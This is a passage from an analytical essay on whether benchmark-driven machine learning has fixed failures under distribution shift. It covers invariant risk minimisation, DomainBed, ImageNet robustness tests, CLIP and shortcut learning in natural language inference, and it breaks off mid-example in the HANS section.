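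This goes further than the usual complaint about benchmarks. The training data contained every pixel, so there are no unseen inputs on which the networks could differ, and no test of their output can tell them apart. The difference appears only when somebody alters the networks or trains them on something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* relates this to the causal argument. The 2025 paper notes that two representations can match on everything observed and still predict different effects from an intervention.

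A result about one image of a skull may not carry over to language models, and Kumar and colleagues say that their domain is a toy. They do not claim that breeding is a better way to train networks, and they leave open whether more data would reduce the disorder. Their evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese in each of three trials. GPT-4 got both right, but we cannot tell from the answers alone whether it had acquired a single way of adding or enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

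Two papers from November 2026 take the idea further. In one of them, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) asked whether orderly networks are better at keeping what they have learned. In their simplest experiment, a network computes y = |x|. They built one version by hand so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others from scratch. They then retrained each network on only positive values of x, towards a new slope and back, many times. The hand-built networks stayed much more accurate on negative values, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with pictures. The advantage depended on the new pattern suiting the network's organisation and not differing too much from the old one. Internal order therefore has effects that cannot be seen from a score on the original task, at least in very small networks.

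Kumar and colleagues suggested that orderly networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, got some of the same benefit from gradient descent. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first for activity that was hard to reconstruct. Networks that drew pictures became visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, a transformer normally fits its training examples quickly and only much later begins to solve new ones. With the penalty, it reached that point in about a twelfth of the training steps, not counting the computation used to train the second network. If the method works on large models, the disorder Kumar and colleagues found will look like one of Kuhn's puzzles, solved by adding a term to the loss function.

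### A rival to empirical risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed what they called "a novel learning paradigm". Most machine learning begins by splitting the data at random, and they objected to this. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of being a cow. Shuffling the pictures together destroys that clue. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore kept the data from each source in a separate "environment" and looked for correlations that were the same in all of them.

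They illustrate the problem with three variables. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. When σ² is 10, the best linear prediction is 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂. When σ² is 20, it is 0.05·X₁ + 0.95·X₂. Ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on X₂, an effect of Y, because it predicts Y with less noise than X₁ does. But that prediction fails badly if somebody sets X₂ by hand, because changing X₂ does not change Y. If the model uses only X₁, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments, and it stays 1 whatever happens to X₂.

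Invariant risk minimisation looks for such stable predictors in a network. It splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ as the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

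The condition rules out features whose relation to the label varies, because each environment would then want a different classifier. Checking it exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem inside another one, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here w is a number that multiplies the output. If changing w would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

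Their best-known test uses coloured handwritten digits. The label says whether a digit is below 5, except that the experimenters flip a random 25% of the labels. They then tint each digit red or green to match the label most of the time in training and rarely in the test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the settings:

| | Colour agrees with the label | Shape agrees with the label |
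|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 80% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 10% | 75% |

In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. When colour and shape disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule ignores shape altogether. That rule would get 85% in training and 10% in the test, far worse than guessing. Better tuning would not help, because ordinary training is meant to find the rule that best fits the training data, and here that rule relies on colour. Colour breaks the condition set by invariant risk minimisation, because a red digit should make the classifier 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape should make it 75% confident in both. In the original experiment, ordinary training classified about 17% of the test digits correctly and invariant risk minimisation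 about 67%, not far below the 75% that shape allows.

Invariant risk minimisation proved fragile even on digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that, when the original code was run on a different colouring scheme, the method did no better than ordinary training, although a network that saw the digits in grey solved the task perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes further variants on which the version with the penalty fails, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is not. These failures count against the penalty more than against the principle, but researchers could only use the version with the penalty.

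### How the rival fared

The most influential comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation. They noted that researchers were publishing many methods for coping with new domains and testing them under different conditions, so they built DomainBed, a shared testbed with seven collections of images. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each method trains on all the domains but one and is then tested on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods, including invariant risk minimisation, with 20 random choices of settings each, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

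They concluded that carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation was as good as anything available. On four of the collections, they compared it with the best results in earlier papers:

| Collection | Best earlier method | Ordinary training in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The comparison in the table makes ordinary training look slightly better than it should, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. Within DomainBed, however, every method had the same advantages.

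Researchers still use these collections, and invariant risk minimisation still trails ordinary training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports accuracy on PACS of 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation and 85.5% for ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives 81.1% and 83.8%. The best method in that second comparison reaches 87.3%, so some specialised methods now beat ordinary training, but the gain of 3.5 percentage points is modest.

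*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), by Nastl and Hardt, avoided one possible source of failure, the difficulty of finding causal features in pixels. It used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, where the data come as tables with named columns. For each task, Nastl and Hardt picked out the columns that plausibly cause the outcome, trained models on those alone, and compared them with models trained on every column. The models with every column were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the causal models.

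This is the strongest evidence against the practical promise of causal methods. Columns that do not cause an outcome can still help predict it in a new place, and a model that ignores them loses that information. Tables also leave out many causes, and other columns may partly stand in for them. These results do not refute the theory, which is about protection against arbitrary interventions, because the shifts in these datasets were milder. But a hospital that wants a model for its own patients needs one that works under the shifts it is likely to meet.

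### Were these fair tests?

Kuhn observed that each side in a dispute between paradigms uses its own paradigm to defend itself. Advocates of causal methods can say that researchers did this when they judged a rival to benchmark-driven learning by its benchmark score.

Part of this complaint is about how researchers choose a model's settings. They usually hold back some training data and pick the settings that score best on it. With the coloured digits, a model that uses colour scores 85% on such data and a model that uses shape scores 75%, so this procedure would pick the shortcut even if the method had found the right answer. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz knew that every selection rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. They tried three rules, but did not accept the one that uses data from the test domain as a valid way to run a benchmark. They consider a method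 incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, which seems reasonable, since anyone who uses the method will have to choose them somehow.

The more damaging criticism is about the datasets. If a spurious correlation is harmful, relying on it raises a model's ordinary accuracy and lowers its accuracy under shift, as relying on colour does with the digits. On many popular benchmarks, however, models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better under shift, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that such benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. Sketches look different from photographs, but there may be no feature that predicts "dog" in the photographs and "horse" in the sketches. If that is right, the success of ordinary training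 on these benchmarks is little evidence about shortcuts. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes that, for a fair test, the non-causal correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the test data.

Averages can also conceal harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches a benchmark's test data for groups of similar examples on which the usual pattern breaks down, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Because the program looks for failures, we cannot infer from its results how a typical group behaves, but they do show that a high average can coexist with serious failures. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) makes the same point with coloured digits, where standard methods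 kept high accuracy in two domains but collapsed in the one with the colours reversed.

Pretraining complicates matters further, because sketches, for example, are hardly a new domain for a network that has already seen millions of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol does not properly account for pretrained networks, which may already have information about the supposedly unseen domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in the standard collections are poorly separated and that CLIP, a large model trained on captioned web images, does well on them without further training.

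The reply to the whole complaint is that Arjovsky and colleagues offered invariant risk minimisation as a way to perform well in environments unlike those in training, and DomainBed measured performance in such environments. An advocate may now say that the claim covered only harmful correlations that reverse. Narrowing the claim is legitimate, but the advocate then needs evidence that such reversals are common outside the laboratory, and a method that handles them reliably. The failures on other coloured digits, where the test did suit the theory, show that invariant risk minimisation was not yet such a method.

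The complaint is therefore only partly right. DomainBed does not show that ordinary training avoids shortcuts, because models that rely on them may still score well on most of its datasets. But together with the work on digits and tables, it does show that researchers who kept to ordinary training were not rejecting a working alternative. On Kuhn's account, that is reason enough for the field to have kept its paradigm. It does not justify overstating what the paradigm had achieved. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that people who study generalisation tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. They could have dropped that assumption without having a replacement for empirical risk minimisation.

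## Did robustness benchmarks repair image recognition?

The assumption that large datasets guarantee accuracy in deployment has been tested longest in image recognition. Researchers in that field were documenting failures under distribution shift before deep learning became dominant, and they have built robustness benchmarks ever since. If these benchmarks led to real repairs, accuracy should have risen both on the benchmarks and under shifts that nobody had prepared for.

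### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, invented a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets to tell which dataset a picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could only guess, and would be right 8% of the time. It was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

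The collections differed partly because they had different purposes, since one might cover city streets and another the countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with only cars, cropped from five collections. The classifier identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 showed mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe often showed cars partly hidden behind other objects.

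These differences made recognition worse. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six collections separately and tested them on all six. The classifiers scored an average of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The loss ranged from 7% for classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC to 73% for those trained on Caltech-101.

Torralba and Efros also made the central complaint of the absorption view, nine years before Geirhos and colleagues named shortcut learning. They described image datasets as a series of reactions to earlier ones. Researchers had assembled Caltech-101 from the web because professional stock photographs were too polished, and later collections showed cluttered scenes because Caltech-101 put a single object in the centre. They wrote that this might be progress, but could also be seen as "a bit of a vicious cycle", in which researchers reject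 a dataset for its biases and then build another with much the same biases in a different form. They thought the field did not clearly understand where the biases came from.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections, which their makers intended to be broad. They trained a modern network on a million pictures each from YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. The network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where chance was 33.3%. With six collections, it identified 69.2%, where chance was about 17%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the three-way task, although they could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked.

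Better networks are only part of the reason for these high scores. AlexNet, the network from 2012, reached 77.8% on the same three collections, so the larger supply of training pictures must have mattered too. A network still scored 68.4% after Liu and He shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, so it was not just detecting traces of file compression. They also drew three sets at random from a single collection. A network could memorise these sets perfectly when they were small, but it could only guess which set new pictures came from. The real collections must therefore differ in content, though Liu and He could not say exactly how. The volunteers mentioned white backgrounds and products in DataComp, and people and scenery in YFCC.

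A network that can tell datasets apart could use the differences as a shortcut when it recognises objects, though it does not necessarily do so. But Liu and He also trained a separate network on each of the six collections, without labels, and every network did best on the collection it had trained on. Mixing the collections gave the best average. Perhaps few people in the field would have found any of this strange. Of the nine computer vision researchers who guessed in advance how accurately a network would tell the datasets apart, seven said 80% or more. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), dataset classification, the experiment that exposed the vicious cycle, is now a widely adopted tool for measuring bias in collections ranging from brain scans to number plates.

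### Harder versions of ImageNet

The best-known robustness benchmark for images is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's test pictures and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each kind comes in five strengths, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at strength s, the corruption error is

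CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

The final score is the average over all 15 kinds, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a widely used network, improved on AlexNet with a score of 76.7, but it also made far fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score from the additional errors that the corruptions cause. That score barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, so networks had become better at recognising objects but not at coping with degraded pictures.

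Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions, since earlier work had shown that a network trained on one type of blur may not cope with another. They also predicted that improved scores on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions were numerous and diverse.

Other researchers collected new photographs instead of altering old ones. The rebuilt test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, known as ImageNetV2, involves the mildest shift, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if the drop came from years of tuning models on the same test pictures. When the team kept only the easiest of its candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original levels. Small decisions about which pictures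 to keep changed accuracy by as much as five years of research had.

*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, came closest to Pfungst's method because it deliberately removed suspected cues. Its photographs show objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so none of these helps to predict the label. Performance on *ObjectNet* was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by downloading a large number of photographs and deleting every one that ResNet-50 recognised, which left 7,500. This procedure finds difficult pictures without anyone having to know why they are difficult.

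### Robustness beyond accuracy

A model that is better at recognising objects usually does better on all these tests, so a higher score under shift need not mean that anyone has dealt with the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. One model falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher under shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

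To separate the two, they plotted the results of 78 ordinary models and fitted a curve β, which gives the accuracy one would expect under shift from a model's accuracy on the ordinary test. A model's effective robustness ρ is the difference between what it achieves and what the curve predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. For ImageNetV2, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* gives the straight line β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percentages, which serves as a rough β. The network ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on ImageNetV2. The network's actual score was 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, which is practically zero.

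A fix could raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy both with and without the shift, so Taori and colleagues also wanted a fix to raise the model's accuracy under shift.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Researchers had tried to make 86 of the models more robust by altering the training pictures, training on adversarial examples or changing the architecture. Many of these fixes worked against artificial alterations, but most achieved little or nothing on natural photographs. The correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so the prediction that corruption scores would indicate general gains had largely failed. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05.

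There were exceptions. One method of altering the training pictures raised effective robustness by 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet's objects. Adversarially trained models' predictions were also more consistent from one video frame to the next, though on average these models were less accurate under this shift than models without the training. ImageNet-A's photographs turned out to be difficult mainly for one generation of networks. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level each additional point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A.

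Only more training data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. The best such model was trained on an additional 300 million pictures, which cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million pictures had slightly lower effective robustness than an ordinary one. Taori and colleagues concluded that the problem would probably require new algorithmic ideas. In the same year, the DomainBed results were similarly discouraging for methods designed to cope with new domains.

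### CLIP

A large improvement came the next year from a model not designed for these benchmarks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenAI had trained it to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

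Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model never trained on ImageNet could not exploit correlations that hold only there, so it should be much more robust. On seven natural shifts, their model CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. One of the smaller CLIP models scored 63.4% on ImageNet. The line above predicts 50.2% on ImageNetV2 for that score, but the model got 56.0%, an effective robustness of 5.8 points.

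Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equated to about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. It rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. This is the clearest evidence that a model can score higher on a benchmark without doing better elsewhere. They asked whether the additional points came from exploiting spurious correlations, and said they had no confident answer.

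CLIP also did badly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is one of the oldest tests in the field. It got 88% of them right, fewer than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in the training data, and concluded that CLIP did little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalisation.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP was more robust on photographs. They trained CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same captioned ImageNet pictures. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model were about equally robust, and neither came close to the original CLIP. The original's advantage therefore had to come from OpenAI's choice of pictures rather than from learning from captions. The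 improvement was also narrower than it first seemed. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except on natural shifts.

### Better features or familiar pictures?

Broad training data could help by teaching a network features that work in unfamiliar conditions, or by making those conditions familiar. ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, is a severe shift for a network trained on photographs. CLIP trained on images from the web, which include many drawings, so ImageNet-Sketch may not be a shift for it.

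Radford and colleagues had looked for test pictures that also appeared in their training data. On a typical dataset about 2% did, and the overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But this check finds only duplicates. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a stricter one in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. For ImageNet-Sketch, they started with about 200 million captioned pictures from LAION and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test drawing more closely than anything in ImageNet did. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get about 14%. Most of CLIP's advantage remained, and they concluded that similarity between training and test pictures was not the main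 explanation.

They also pointed out a weakness in the experiment. Removing the sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch leaves plenty of sketches of other animals, from which a network can still learn what drawings look like. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed all "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to pick out 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. They found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in the data from the 2023 experiment, more than ten million, were still renditions.

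They trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on photographs and renditions separately, after cleaning the test sets in the same way.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random pictures from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

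CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more data does not seem to reduce the effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

The two experiments are consistent. CLIP needed drawings in its training data to do well, but it did not need images very close to particular test drawings. The second explanation is therefore mostly right for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

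But "illusion" is too strong a description of CLIP in general. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as the one trained on everything, so CLIP's advantage on those tests did not depend on drawings. It could still depend on having similar pictures in its training data, because photographs from the web include plenty of odd angles and cluttered rooms. The dispute remains open for ordinary photographs because testing this would require removing all those with unusual viewpoints from the training data, and the 2023 paper notes that it is not clear that the pictures in a test such as ImageNet-A form a separate category at all.

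Training on sketches is a good way to get a program to recognise sketches. But ImageNet-Sketch was meant to test how well a network recognises a kind of picture it was not trained on, and it no longer does that for networks trained on web images, which include sketches.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C has become outdated in the same way. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION. Hendrycks and Dietterich had advised against training on the corruptions, but anyone who trains on web images now unintentionally does something close to that.

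Li, Klein and colleagues, among them Robert Geirhos, responded with a new benchmark. They invented six distortions so artificial that a network is unlikely to have been trained on them, and applied them to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. To check whether the distortions were unfamiliar, they measured how far different sets of pictures were from LAION. The distance was about 70 for the new pictures and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also compared the accuracy of one large model, trained on LAION and ImageNet, before and after further training on the distortions.

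| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Horizontal glitches and shifted colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic made of other small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers cut from other pictures | 24.6% | 67.4% |

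The right-hand column shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to recognise the objects, and that somebody could easily defeat the benchmark by training on it. Li, Klein and colleagues think the retrained model probably relied on spurious features, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, showing them each picture for 2.5 seconds. On the mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best of 58 models did about as well as the best person, although people did better on the most severe vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on distorted pictures.

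This is the strongest evidence that image recognition has become more robust in a general way, because nobody had trained these models for these distortions. But the models do not seem to have become robust by seeing as people do. Li, Klein and colleagues measured how consistently models and people made mistakes on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The values lay between 0 and 0.4, much as they had for older models. The team suspects that current models combine many cues, very likely including the background, so that spoiling one cue no longer ruins the result. If so, these models still use shortcuts, but they use several together, and a test that removes one at a time will not expose them.

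Researchers still use the older tests. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026) presents a method for adapting CLIP to the images it receives at test time, and reports gains of 0.7 to 1.7 points over the strongest competitor on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares such methods and finds that the best one depends on the kind of shift. Choosing the best method therefore requires knowing which shift to expect.

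Work on the new algorithmic ideas that Taori and colleagues hoped for also continues. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces the transformer in CLIP with a different architecture, Mamba, and beats the best transformer in its comparison by an average of 2.0 points across five variants of ImageNet. On one of the five, it also beats a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many pictures. That result suggests that more data may not be the only way to improve robustness, though a single test cannot show that architecture matters more than data.

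### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues had proposed that many of these failures arose because networks relied more on texture than on shape. In 2019 they made pictures with contradictory cues, such as the outline of a cat filled in with the skin of an elephant. People mostly called this a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly labelled it an elephant. The team then trained networks on pictures with scrambled textures. These networks relied more on shape and coped better with several kinds of distortion.

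This work is a counterexample to the claim that researchers only built benchmarks. Geirhos and colleagues identified a cue, predicted which changes would cause trouble and derived a remedy. However, Taori and colleagues included networks trained this way in their tests and found that such fixes rarely help on new photographs, with these networks no exception.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged this explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that a picture with contradictory cues forces a network to choose between them and does not reveal how much it needs either one. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how far accuracy fell each time. By this method, networks like those Geirhos and colleagues had studied relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and more recent networks relied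 on it less. Both results can be true, since a network may follow texture when the cues conflict and still depend more on shape when they agree. But "networks recognise objects by texture" was too simple a summary. Results on LAION-C suggest the same for current models, because its vertical lines and glitches destroy texture and the best models still did about as well as people.

### Adversarial examples

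Adversarial examples, which Ilyas and colleagues studied, have been harder to fix than any of the other failures. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that new defences often quickly failed against new attacks. Researchers have since set up leaderboards with standardised attacks, so a defence can no longer look good merely because its inventors tested it against weak ones.

Scores on these leaderboards have risen slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) set a record of 74% accuracy on adversarially altered versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, three points above the previous best. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs is close to 100%. They estimated that people would get about 90% of the altered pictures right, since some alterations make the object hard to recognise. They also estimated that networks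 would level off at about the same figure if developers kept enlarging them and their training sets, but reaching it this way would take an impractical amount of computing.

More web data fixed the failures on blur and sketches, but it does not fix this one, because the web has no large supply of adversarial pictures to learn from. Researchers are still developing defences. *ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026) compares its defence for CLIP with six others that appeared at conferences in 2025 and 2026, and outperforms them against the stronger attacks.

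Defenders of benchmarks can cite this as a case where the leaderboard worked as it should, because it has made the lack of a solution very hard to deny.

### Solved, covered or left standing

Nobody has resolved any of these failures the way Clairaut resolved his discrepancy, by finding the error that caused it, but their outcomes differ a good deal.

| Failure | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Noise, blur and other common corruptions | Mostly covered by more data, with some general improvement |
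| Sketches and paintings | Covered by more data |
| New photographs of familiar objects | Reduced, for reasons still in dispute |
| Reliance on texture | Less severe than it first seemed, and weaker in newer networks |
| Adversarial examples | Left standing |
| Differences between datasets that networks can detect | Left standing |

Lakatos would ask whether the repairs predicted anything new. The fixes designed for robustness benchmarks before 2021 were mostly degenerating, because they seldom helped beyond the kind of alteration that had prompted them. Radford and colleagues made the riskier prediction that a model not trained on ImageNet would be much more robust on tests derived from it, and they were right. Later models' success on LAION-C is even more impressive, because developers trained most of them before its distortions existed. Training on broad data has therefore been at least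 partly progressive in Lakatos's sense.

Image recognition improved under unfamiliar conditions while its practitioners kept to ordinary training and bigger datasets, which is awkward for critics of benchmarks. Defenders have to accept that the improvement did not come from competing on robustness benchmarks, although without those benchmarks nobody could have measured it or shown that the earlier fixes had failed. The progress is also poorly understood. Radford and colleagues expected CLIP to be robust because it had not trained on ImageNet, but later work traced much of its advantage to the data it had trained on. Nobody can yet predict which unfamiliar pictures a model will handle, except by checking whether its training data contained something similar.

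## Did the failures return in language models?

Material that is unfamiliar to a language model is even harder to find, because developers train these models on much of the public web. But researchers had found shortcuts in language processing before the models grew so large, mostly in a task called natural language inference. In this task, a program reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). This looks like a good test of understanding, because it seems to require knowing what both texts mean.

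### Half of the question was enough

Researchers built the main datasets by paying people online to write examples. Each worker saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52–54% of the time on its successor, MultiNLI.

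It could do this because the workers left clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts. To contradict a premise quickly, workers added a word such as "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many of the captions described dogs, so the word "cat" suggested a contradiction. To write something that was certainly true, workers made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For the neutral label, they often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example about two dogs in a field used the words "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

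Models that read both sentences seemed to use the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which their classifier got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard score is about twice the rate of guessing, so the model must have learned something besides these clues, but less than one would infer from its overall score of 86.5%.

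Deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue that a hypothesis was neutral or entailed. Having language models write the hypotheses instead of workers did not solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the label from these hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on those written by people, which suggests that the models' writing shares patterns of its own.

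### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that involves both sentences. If the judge was paid by the actor, then the actor paid the judge. A model can get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its own words. To tell which, one can swap the two people in the premise:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
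- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

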